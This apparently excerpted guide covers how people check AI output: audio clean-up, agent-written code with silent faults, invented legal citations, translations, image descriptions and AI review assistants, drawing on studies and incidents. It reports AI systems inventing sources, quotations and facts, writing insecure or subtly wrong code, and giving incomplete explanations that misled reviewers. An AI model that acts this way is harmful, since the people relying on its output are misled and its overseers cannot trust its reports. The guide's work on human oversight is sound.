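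A dub can also go wrong when its script is right. The voice may misread a price, stress the wrong word, sound cheerful while reading a safety warning, or use a Brazilian accent in an advertisement for customers in Portugal. The script can have any of the faults of a written translation, which a later section covers.

Clean-up tools change recordings in the speaker's own language. Some let an editor cut speech by deleting words from its transcript, and also remove pauses and hesitations. In *How AI is Ruining Dialogue Production*, an episode of the Production Expert podcast, the sound designers Eloise Whitmore and Tony Churnside argue that such editing destroys the natural pace of speech and that automatic enhancement strips voices of their character. They accept that the tools can rescue a bad recording. This is the opinion of two experienced people in a sponsored programme, but an editor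 can easily test it on their own recordings.

For example, an interviewer asks a manager, "Did you know about the leak?" The manager waits three seconds and says "No." If the software removes the pause, every word is still correct, but the manager sounds much more certain. Checking the words in the transcript against the recording would not reveal the change.

Cleaning up a recording can also change its words. Heavy noise reduction can remove the faint "t" that separates "can't" from "can". A generative tool that rebuilds a muffled voice may produce a clear but wrong sound that the listener has no reason to suspect.

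### A listening procedure

The steps below combine common studio practice with the findings above. A short social media clip may need only the first step, while a court transcript needs the sixth in full.

1. Write down what the recording is for and where people will hear it. Then play it through once without stopping, at an ordinary volume, and again on the kind of device the audience will use. Take breaks, and don't give final approval at the end of a long session.

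2. Match the levels before comparing two versions. A loudness meter, which most audio editing programs include, shows how loud each one is on average. If the processed version is 5 decibels louder, turn it down by 5. The remaining difference should be no more than a few tenths of a decibel.

3. Compare the versions blind, with software or another person hiding which is which. Knowing or guessing the source can affect the verdict. Chang and Jing's listeners gave different ratings to melodies they believed were human and melodies they believed were AI, even when all of them were AI. In the tests that Keller describes, telling people that a voice was AI reduced their trust by 27%, even when the voice was human.

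4. Listen to the difference signal, which is what remains after subtracting the processed recording from the original. If a clean-up tool has removed only hiss, the difference will contain only hiss. Fragments of words mean that it has changed the speech too. The two files must line up exactly and match in level, since a mismatch of half a decibel leaves a copy of the whole recording about 25 decibels below the original. The method is no use for a newly generated song, which has no original, or for a tool that rebuilds the voice or changes its timing.

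5. Play the separate tracks, such as voice, music and effects, one at a time. Music can cover a clumsy edit in the voice that will become obvious when someone reuses the voice alone. Then listen to the full mix again, because a flaw that nobody can hear there may not need fixing. If the generator supplies only a finished mix, software can split it into parts, but may add flaws of its own.

6. Check the transcript against the recording. Start with the silences, the stretches of music and the beginning and end of the file, where any text at all is suspicious. Next check names, numbers and words such as "not", and search for stray instances of "thank you" and "yes". Transcribing the file twice can help, since Koenecke and colleagues found inventions by looking for text that changed between runs. Agreement proves little, because recognisers often fall back on the same stock phrases. If every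 word matters, someone must follow the text through the whole recording and listen for missing speech too. Spot checks are not enough. An hour contains 360 ten-second segments, and at the 1.4% rate that Koenecke and colleagues measured, about five would have invented text. Playing a random tenth of the segments would miss all five about 59% of the time.

7. Give a dub to a native speaker of its language who also understands the original. This person should first listen without the script, to hear whether the speech is natural and clear, and then compare it with the original line by line. A native speaker who does not know the original language can do only the first part.

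### Scoring the blind test

Suppose the owner wants to know whether a clean-up tool has audibly changed the narrator's voice. In each round, a program plays the original and the cleaned version, then repeats one of them at random. The listener must say which version was repeated.

Someone guessing in all 16 rounds can produce 65,536 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and 2,517 of these have at least 12 right answers. The chance of scoring 12 or more by guessing is therefore about 3.8%, which is low enough for most purposes. A score of 11 or more is weaker evidence, because a guesser reaches it about 10.5% of the time.

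The listener must fix the number of rounds in advance and count every attempt. Someone who only guesses has about an 18% chance of getting at least 12 answers right in at least one of five separate tests.

A score below 12 does not prove that the versions sound the same. A listener who can hear the difference and is right 70% of the time will score at least 12 out of 16 in only about 45% of tests. More rounds would help, though listener fatigue may offset some of the benefit. A score of 12 or more shows only that the listener can hear a difference. To find out which version is better for the video, the owner has to ask likely customers which one they prefer, again with the levels matched and the labels hidden.

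## Reviewing code, reports and legal papers

Reviewers of code and documents often miss faults that have no obvious signs, usually because they check other parts, which are correct, and never look at the faulty one.

### Silent faults in an agent's code

Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks each. An AI agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible fault, which made the automatic checks supplied with the task fail and display a comment about the problem. In the last two, it had a silent fault, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case.

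Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the task description. The experimenters had also told them that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, so a pass did not guarantee correct code. Even so, participants fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults that had a usable result.

Participants did at least one check beyond the supplied ones in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 40 did they check a risk that came from the task's own requirements. In 35 of those 40, the check produced evidence of the fault, and in 30 the participant recognised it. They fixed 26 of these faults, and another two in other ways, such as reading through the code.

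The main difficulty for participants was knowing what to suspect. Of the 43 failures, 29 happened because the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. In six of these, the participant relied on the supplied checks alone. In the other 23, the participant did only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work. Misreading the evidence caused only five failures.

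### A test that exposes the fault

One task was to calculate how much each club member owed. The program had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's faulty version also ignored refunds.

Suppose a member's account has a charge of 40. These are the results of four possible tests:

| Entries in the account | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
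| Charge of 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Charge of 40 and a cancelled charge of 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Charge of 40 and a refund of 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Charge of 40 and a refund of 40 | 0 | 40 |

Neither of the first two tests reveals the fault. The second looks careful because it covers one of the written requirements, but not the one that would reveal the fault. Either of the last two tests exposes it. Charging and refunding equal sums is especially convenient because anyone can see that the answer should be zero.

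Participants fixed this fault in nine of 12 cases, but they fixed another fault in only one of 12. In that case, the program was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 11:00 and the next starting then. To notice this, a participant had to think of testing back-to-back classes.

### Skill, confidence and time

More skilled programmers did better. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these percentages amount to about two faults and eight faults. (The earlier cost example borrowed these two rates for reviewers B and A.)

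Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the faults they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. A manager may learn more by asking what a reviewer checked than how sure the reviewer is.

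Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the fault, so the gap does not prove that five more minutes of review would have helped on the other tasks.

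After the first three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent faults in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of those checks dealt with relevant risks, and they interpreted the evidence better. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Reviewers at work may not have that suspicion, and a later section covers how quickly the effect of a visible failure seemed to fade.

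The overall catch rate of 39% is a poor estimate of the share of silent faults that programmers catch in ordinary work. The tasks were short, the experimenters had planted the faults, and the rate varied from 8% to 75% across tasks. A programmer at work may know the software far better than these participants did, but may also have thousands of lines to review.

### Reviewing assertions instead of code

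One proposal for reducing the work is to have programmers review short assertions about what a program should do, rather than the program itself. But the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study caught only about half of the incorrect assertions, and some mistakes were much harder to see than others.

One function had to return the numbers that two lists had in common, giving each number once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. An AI-generated assertion gave the answer as [1, 1], so it would have reported an error in a correct program. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, although 92% recognised that a correct assertion for the same function was right.

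Participants did better when they could compare an assertion with the written description point by point. For another function, the description required all numbers to be whole, and 75% of participants noticed that something was wrong with an assertion that left this out. In a follow-up study, ten people thought aloud as they worked. They often tried an example that would make the assertion fail, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. When they relied partly on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

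AI-generated explanations did not help overall. Participants were less accurate when an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions than when it was exact. They were also more confident with incomplete explanations than with none (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). A reviewer who reads an agent's summary of its code before the code itself could have the same problem.

Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experienced programmers judged assertions better, but skill did seem to matter in the experiment with the agent. One possible reason is that the agent's users could run the code, and experienced programmers may be better at choosing what to run. The difference could also be due to chance, since few beginners and few advanced programmers used the agent. The assertions came from two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining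 mistakes may not be any easier to spot.

### The strain of checking code

Engineers who are responsible for AI-generated code may feel obliged to read all of it. One interviewee in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described going through results "line by line" because "I'm accountable for it", and said AI had made the work harder.

Fan, Liu and colleagues tried to measure the effort of checking AI output in an experiment with 60 people and three Python tasks. According to CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, an online review of their paper, they compared working unaided with three ways of using the same AI model. AI made people faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. But stress and fatigue rose over the session, partly because of the effort of checking. The researchers estimated this effort from failed runs, pauses, rewritten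 code, window switches and the time before the code first compiled. These signs are indirect, since a person can also pause to plan the next step.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports the opposite result for workload. Using AI to understand existing code increased people's workload, regardless of their experience or the size of the code. The results probably differ because AI that writes code takes over a job, while someone who uses AI to understand code still has to read the code and also compare it with the AI's explanation. Reviewing code is closer to the second situation, so an employer who adds an AI explainer to lighten reviewers' workload should measure whether it does.

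### Code that works and is insecure

Suppose AI writes a search box for the shop's website. It shows the right dishes when a customer types "casserole", and it passes every test with an ordinary word. But if the program copies the visitor's text straight into a database command, an attacker can type database code instead and perhaps obtain every customer's address. Programmers call this SQL injection. The usual remedy is to send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database handles it only as text.

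Comparing the program with the request would not reveal this fault, because the owner asked for a search box and did not mention attackers.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 200 tasks from open-source projects. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the tasks but secure code for only 10.5%. The researchers chose tasks on which human programmers had written insecure code, so the gap would probably be smaller in everyday work, and newer models may do better. Still, the result shows that a reviewer learns little about security from seeing that a feature works.

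### An order for checking code

Nobody has tested the following steps as a complete procedure, but they address the points where the participants in these studies failed. The shop owner could do the first four for a simple billing program without reading any code.

1. **List the requirements before looking at the result.** For the billing program, charges add to the balance, refunds reduce it and cancelled charges do not count. Add requirements that nobody thought to write down, such as who may see the balances and what should happen if someone types a word where a number belongs.

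2. **Match the supplied tests to the list.** Write next to each requirement which test covers it. If no test includes a refund, a pass provides no evidence about refunds.

3. **Invent tests for what is left.** Choose inputs for which a correct program and a plausible faulty one would give different answers, and write down the right answer before running anything. Good places to look include exact boundaries, duplicate entries, entries in the wrong order, and words that differ only in capital letters. All of these exposed silent faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks.

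4. **Run the tests and compare the answers.** The agent can write some of them, but the reviewer still has to know which fault each one would expose. One participant ran tests that the agent had written, which is useful only if they cover the right risks.

5. **Read the code where a fault would do the most harm.** This includes passwords, payments and access to personal data. The owner needs an engineer for this step, and for anything that strangers can reach over the internet, preferably one who knows security.

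6. **Run every test again after a correction.** A repair to the refunds may break the cancellations.

### Wrong citations and wrong inferences

A reviewer can't run a document like a program, so they have to check its claims in other ways. Suppose AI writes the shop owner a report containing this passage: "A trade survey found that shops with cooking demonstrations sold 30% more pans. Demonstrations would therefore raise your sales by about 30%."

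The survey may not exist, or may give a different figure. Anyone who can search for it and read it can find these faults. Even if the figure is right, the conclusion may be wrong, because shops that hold demonstrations may have been larger or busier to begin with. To find that fault, a reviewer needs to know something about shops and about how to compare groups.

Legal papers have the same kinds of fault. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists four mistakes AI makes in law and what can catch each one. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, an American non-profit that publishes court records. The table below adds the owner's report for comparison.

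| Fault | In the owner's report | In a legal paper | What finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The survey does not exist | The case does not exist | A search |
| Misstated source | The survey gives another figure | The case does not support the point | Reading the source |
| Outdated source | A newer survey contradicts it | A later ruling has overturned the case | A record of later changes |
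| Bad reasoning | The shops differed from the start | The argument gives up a point the client needed | Knowledge of the subject and the situation |

The Free Law Project offers a free tool for detecting invented citations. A lawyer pastes in a citation and the tool finds the case, if it has a record of it. A version for software developers can check a whole document against more than 18 million citations. Neither version shows whether a case supports the argument. A missing record does not prove that a case is invented, so a lawyer should search elsewhere before accusing anyone.

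The last kind of fault may matter more as AI improves. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or left out good arguments from earlier filings. Checking every citation in such a brief would not reveal these faults.

### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but according to Hicks, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases in the UK by the end of October.

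The problem may be shrinking. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The first seven or eight weeks of the fourth quarter added 117, a pace that would bring that quarter's total to about 200. Charlotin mainly attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and does not think the overall total is large, all things considered. But the latest figure could rise as more decisions are found, and the database can include only inventions somebody noticed. The database is also better evidence about invented cases than about real cases that are misused, which are harder to spot.

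People still need to check answers from AI tools that search a legal database before responding. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, in which 17% to 33% of such tools' answers contained invented or false content. Those tools have probably improved since.

An English case shows that a second approval may not catch a false citation. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written record cited a nonexistent Court of Appeal judgment three times. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision to continue six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the problem after the CPS sent them the record in October.

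On 29 October 2026, the High Court called the prosecutor's explanation for citing a fictitious case "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, although the court did not establish this. The Crown Prosecution Service had made the same kind of error before (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The second prosecutor may have considered only whether the decision was reasonable and assumed that the first had checked the sources. If so, neither of them looked up the case. An organisation with two reviewers therefore needs to say which one checks the citations.

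Reviewers also need to receive the paper early enough. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief in Delaware with authorities that AI had invented. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined only two. The third said that he had received the filing at the last minute, and took responsibility anyway. (A later section looks at AI assistants for people who review court papers.)

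### A partly refunded report and a list of imaginary books

Businesses and newspapers have made the same mistake. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of the A$440,000 it had paid for a report on automated penalties in the welfare system. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

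Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem when the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of. He told the Associated Press that the book's title sounded preposterous. He was suspicious because he knew the field, but anyone with a library catalogue could have confirmed the problem. Unless the department employed someone with similar knowledge, it would have had to look up every reference.

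In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist but were attributed to real authors. A freelance writer had produced the list with AI for a company that supplies content to newspapers, and he admitted that he had not checked it. The newspaper had not checked it either, so readers were the first to do so. Looking up the titles in a bookshop's catalogue would have taken a few minutes.

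Nobody appears to have checked the sources in these cases until the documents were public, so the cases do not show that people are unable to find invented sources. It is harder to establish what a careful person misses. Embarrassing news stories are poor evidence about that because they are nearly always about faults that were easy to prove.

### Reporters checking summaries of their own stories

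VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day and uses AI to suggest a headline, search terms and other details for each one. A second AI model checks the suggestions first. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes this arrangement and a similar one at the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende.

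At Bergens Tidende, AI writes a summary of a finished story, and the reporter who wrote the story checks it. The newspaper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and two minutes, and that an editor's check adds another minute or two. A reporter would need three to five minutes to write the summary by hand. About one summary in ten needs a correction, usually because of clumsy grammar or a missing point. The development editor said that the summaries "almost never" contain invented facts, and that the newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published in one.

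Reporters can check these summaries quickly because they already know what is in the story. Someone who hadn't worked on the story would have to read it first. But this knowledge only helps reporters check the summary against the story. If the story has the wrong date for a council meeting, a faithful summary will repeat it.

The time saved may also be small. At the slow end of the estimates, the reporter and the editor together spend four minutes on checking, which is at least as long as many summaries take to write by hand. None of the newsrooms had measured these times. There are also no figures on how many faults the journalists miss, or on how many of the second model's rejections are correct. The article discloses that Trattner runs a research centre that receives funding from Bergens Tidende and from VG's owner.

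### Human checkpoints in social science research

A research paper combines many of these difficulties, since it has code, sources, numbers and an argument. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether human checkpoints make AI-generated social science more reliable. A system of AI agents carried out 280 complete studies using data about health, ageing and population, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

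In half of the main experiment's 200 runs, AI did everything, including writing the analysis code. In the other half, AI proposed questions, discussed methods and drafted the paper, but fixed code prepared the data and calculated the results. In these runs, a person also had to choose the question and approve the method before seeing the final results, so that those results could not influence either decision. The person then had to approve the finished paper.

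Three experts judged the studies without knowing which system had produced each one. They found a critical failure in 72% of the fully automated runs and 16% of those with checkpoints and fixed code. The biggest drop was in invented references and other fabrications, which are the easiest faults to look up. They were the main failure in 21 automated runs and 3 of the others. Flawed reasoning about cause and effect was the main failure in 15 automated runs and 5 of the others.

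It would be a mistake to credit the human checkpoints with the whole improvement. A separate experiment with 80 runs tested the two changes separately:

| | With human checkpoints | Without human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI-written code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Checkpoints reduced failures by 15 or 25 percentage points, depending on the code, while fixed code reduced them by 25 or 35. Each figure in the table comes from only 20 runs, so the difference between 20% and 35% is three runs. But the results suggest that an organisation should first move tasks from the AI to ordinary software wherever that software can do them reliably, and then assign people where judgement is necessary.

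The scoring also favoured the checkpoints. The researchers counted a run as a success if the person refused to approve a flawed study, because nothing unreliable was released. That is reasonable for measuring protection, but a person who refused every study would have scored perfectly. The scoring may also explain why the experts found the causal reasoning weak in 35% of the runs with checkpoints, although only 16% counted as failures. The researchers did not measure how long people spent at each checkpoint or whether different people would have made the same decisions.

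In one case, the person at the last checkpoint refused to approve an AI system's paper because of a fault that no search for sources would find. The system had tested whether a health insurance scheme for rural China reduced inflammation by comparing rural people, who could join the scheme, with urban people, who could not. This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the scheme. The results showed that they had already been changing differently before it began, so a later difference could not be attributed to the insurance. Early AI drafts mentioned this problem but understated it.

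### An order for checking a document

The steps below start with checks that almost anyone can do, so that a specialist does not spend an hour on an argument based on a nonexistent survey. As with the steps for code, there is some research support for the individual steps, but nobody has tested the full sequence.

1. **Mark the claims that matter.** These are the ones that would change the reader's decision if they were false. In the owner's report, the 30% figure is one, and the opening remarks about the popularity of cooking are not. Include claims without a source, since AI can invent a fact as easily as a reference.

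2. **Look up every source.** A sample is not enough. If two of 30 citations are invented and the reviewer looks up ten at random, there is about a 44% chance of missing both. An assistant or a search tool can do this step. The reviewer should find each source independently, because asking the same AI system whether its source is real may only produce another invention.

3. **Read the relevant part of each important source.** Check that it makes the claim, that any figure has the right units and date, and that nothing later has overturned it. This takes longer, and for a legal case the reader may need legal training. A reviewer who has to choose should start with the sources behind the most important claims.

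4. **Recalculate the numbers.** If the report says that 30% more pans means 60 more a month, the shop must be selling 200 now. The owner can compare that with the till records.

5. **Give the reasoning to someone who knows the subject.** This person should assume that the sources are right and ask whether the conclusion follows, what else could explain the evidence, and what the document leaves out. For the demonstrations, the answer might be to hold them in one month, compare sales with the same month last year, and see whether similar shops without demonstrations had the same change. For a legal brief, the reviewer also has to know what the client wants, because an argument can be legally correct and still give away something the client needed.

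## When nobody present can judge the output

The last step in checking a document is to give it to someone who knows the subject, but often no such person is available. A shop owner may have to return a Portuguese contract by evening. A blind person may be alone in the kitchen with a bottle of tablets and an app that describes photographs. Someone who can't program may have used AI to build an application that seems to work.

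These users do not have the evidence that would reveal a fault, and they cannot get it by looking at the output for longer.

### A translation the user cannot read

A person who reads only the language of the translation can tell whether it is well written, but not whether it means the same as the original. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites research in which clumsy wording affected people's trust in a translation more than changes in meaning did. The shop owner, by contrast, can read the English instructions but not the Portuguese output.

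Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, studied people in the owner's position. They recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish and showed them 20 pieces of COVID-19 guidance in English, each with a Spanish translation. Half of the translations were good enough to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, and half needed a bilingual person to review them first. Participants judged each translation unaided, then with one of four aids.

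| Aid | What participants saw | Correct decisions | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | Answers to the same questions, taken from the English original and from the back-translation | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | The Spanish, translated back into English by software | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| AI explanation | A short assessment of the translation's quality | 69.3% | 13.3% |
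| Error highlights | Suspect words marked in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. The highlights brought no significant improvement, probably because they marked words that participants could not read. The difference between the question table and back-translation could be due to chance. With every aid except the AI explanation, participants were significantly better at confirming good translations than at spotting bad ones. Even with the question table, they decided wrongly nearly one time in four.

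Participants rated the AI explanation just as helpful as back-translation and the question table, although it led them to abandon a correct decision almost twice as often. An employer would not have discovered this difference by asking staff which aid they found helpful.

Back-translation works because a change in meaning usually still shows when the text is translated back. If the software translates "one year" as "cinco anos", the owner will read "five years". But two mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the English says that the pottery will eventually replace broken dishes, and the software translates "eventually" as "eventualmente", which means "possibly" in Portuguese. If it then translates "eventualmente" back as "eventually", the owner sees nothing wrong. Translating back can also introduce a mistake that isn't in the Portuguese, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove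 that the Portuguese is wrong. Ki and colleagues cite an earlier study in which back-translation made people more confident in translations without making their decisions more accurate.

### A description of something the user cannot see

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 20 blind and low-vision people to use an app based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks. Participants photographed things, received a description and could then ask questions. The researchers later compared the app's answers with the photographs.

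About 92% of the first descriptions contained nothing invented, but 22.2% of the answers to follow-up questions were incorrect. For questions about text or graphics, 34.6% of answers contained something invented, such as a wrong address, cooking time or medicine dose. This is a serious weakness because people tend to ask follow-up questions about the details that matter to them. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had any blue mould on it. The app answered that it had none, but a friend nearby could see the mould.

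Participants rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. Low ratings typically followed errors that participants discovered by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person, so the average probably doesn't reflect errors that nobody discovered. All 20 participants were experienced users of such apps, and beginners might have noticed fewer errors. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

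Blind users can check the output by touching or smelling the object, photographing it from another angle, trying another app or asking someone who can see. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) adds that most platforms offer few features to help them check, such as a confidence rating or several possible descriptions.

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested offering several descriptions of the same image. Fifteen blind or low-vision people looked for unreliable claims about nine difficult images, including charts and blurred photographs. They had one description for some images and nine, from three AI models, for others. The nine were either listed or merged into a text that pointed out where the models disagreed. Participants picked out an average of 0.53 unreliable claims per image with one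 description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the merged text.

Part of this increase comes from the design, since nine descriptions usually contain more false claims to find than one. Chen and colleagues also did not count the false claims that participants missed, so the study does not show what share they caught. But participants' factual objections were also right more often with the merged text (91 of 104) than with a single description (18 of 23). People with only one description were most often suspicious because it lacked detail. Looking for missing detail is a poor way to find a wrong dose, which can be as detailed as the right one.

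### A program the user cannot read

Suppose the shop owner has AI build a website where customers can book cookery classes. The owner can make a booking, receive the confirmation and check the price, but cannot see whether two customers can both book the last place at the same moment, or whether one customer can open another's booking.

The beginners in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment knew some Python and still fixed only about a sixth of the silent faults, so an owner who knows none should not expect to find many by looking over the code. The owner can, however, test for some faults without reading code. Two people can try to book the last place from two phones at once. The owner can also copy the web address of one customer's booking and open it while logged in as someone else. If the first customer's name and phone number appear, the owner has found a serious fault. If they don't,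 the owner has ruled out only one way of reaching another customer's details.

### Changing the output so that someone can check it

Users in all three cases do better when they have something to compare with the output. The owner can do this by finalizing the contract in English before having it translated. If the AI system writes the contract directly in Portuguese, the owner has no English text to compare with the back-translation.

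Other requests can make other outputs easier to check, but each settles only part of the question.

| Request | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed English text, a translation and a back-translation | Whether a number, a name or a "not" has changed | Mistakes that cancel out, and what the clause means in law |
| A source for each claim, with the exact words quoted | Whether the source exists and contains those words | Whether the source is right, and what other sources say |
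| Tests that the user can run | How the program behaves in the cases tried | How it behaves in all other cases |
| Smaller parts, delivered one at a time | Whether each part works alone | Whether the parts work together |
| Descriptions from several AI models | Where the models disagree | Mistakes that the models share |

The added material is also AI output, so the owner should open the source and run the test instead of accepting the tool's report that everything matches.

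### Software that checks every step

Ordinary software can check some outputs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. A person reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to finish. The communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Further computer checks, described in Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude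 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed it.

A Lean proof proves a formal statement through a chain of small steps. A compact program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from definitions, basic assumptions or results that the kernel has already accepted. The kernel applies the same rules no matter who or what wrote the steps, how long the proof is or whether anyone understands it.

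People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, by reading the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of basic assumptions. Together these are usually far shorter than the proof. A badly written statement can be true but useless. Suppose a programmer proves that the booking site never overfills "any class with more than 12 places and fewer than 10". No class fits that description, so the statement is true however badly the site works, and the kernel will accept the proof.

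A correct statement, such as "no class ever has more bookings than places", would be useful because a proof of it covers every sequence of bookings that the formal description of the program allows, while tests cover only the sequences somebody tries. But the owner could not read the formal statement either, so they would still need the expert. With the proof checker, the expert would have to review only a few lines instead of the whole program.

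This method works only if someone can state precisely what a correct output is. Simple software can confirm that a contract's prices add up, but nobody can write a formal statement of "this contract is good for the shop".

### AI assistants that suggest answers

Another AI system can read Portuguese, describe a label and explain code, so it seems an obvious source of help for someone who can't. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such help improves people's judgement. The 3,957 items came from eight datasets and included factual questions, possible lies by AI models and plans that might be unsafe for an AI agent to carry out. The researchers chose material that both people and AI often misjudge. They collected judgements from 416 paid raters and used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

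Without help, raters answered correctly 62.5% of the time. One assistant used Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to suggest up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. With this help, accuracy was 61.7%. The other assistant used Google's Gemini to split the question into smaller ones, answer those it could with high confidence and leave the rest to the rater. Accuracy with that assistant was 64.5%.

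To see what happened behind these averages, Shi and colleagues divided the items by whether the AI model had answered them correctly on its own. They then calculated two conditional accuracies:

- **q₁** is the share of human answers that are right among the items the AI model got right.
- **q₀** is the share of human answers that are right among the items the AI model got wrong.

If the model is right on a share *a* of all items, overall human accuracy is:

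**a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀**

A reviewer can improve on the AI model's answers only where the model is wrong, so q₀ matters most for review. With the Sonnet assistant, q₀ was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. With the Gemini assistant, it was 21.8%, compared with 36.2%. In contrast, q₁ was 7.3 percentage points higher with Sonnet than without help, and 11.5 points higher with Gemini.

For every 1,000 items, the Sonnet results work out roughly as follows.

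| Right human answers | Where Sonnet was right (653 items) | Where Sonnet was wrong (347 items) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| With suggested answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The raters with help gained 48 right answers and lost 56. An organisation that already has Sonnet's answers would get little from the 48, because Sonnet was right on those items. The 56 lost answers are errors that human reviewers would otherwise have corrected.

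Raters may have leaned towards the model's top answer, even without knowing which one it was. The Sonnet assistant showed its suggestions in random order and hid the model's confidence. Yet when the top answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a dataset about lying and 16% in one about values. The Gemini assistant often left people little to work out, and in one dataset it filled in 96% of the smaller questions itself.

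Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the study does not prove that the assistants caused the differences. The model answers used to sort the items also came from separate runs, so a rater may have seen a different suggestion from the one used for sorting. In two of the datasets, those runs could search the web, while the assistants could not. The results are still worrying for anyone who plans to use such a tool for safety. Raters judging detailed but unsafe plans were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with the Sonnet assistant and 84.9% with the Gemini one.

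### AI assistants that show evidence

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a randomised experiment with legal documents. The experiment used debt cases from Los Angeles in which the alleged debtor had not responded. In such cases the court may rule for the company that claims the debt, but only if the company's documents meet a list of legal requirements. Court lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the company and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment altogether.

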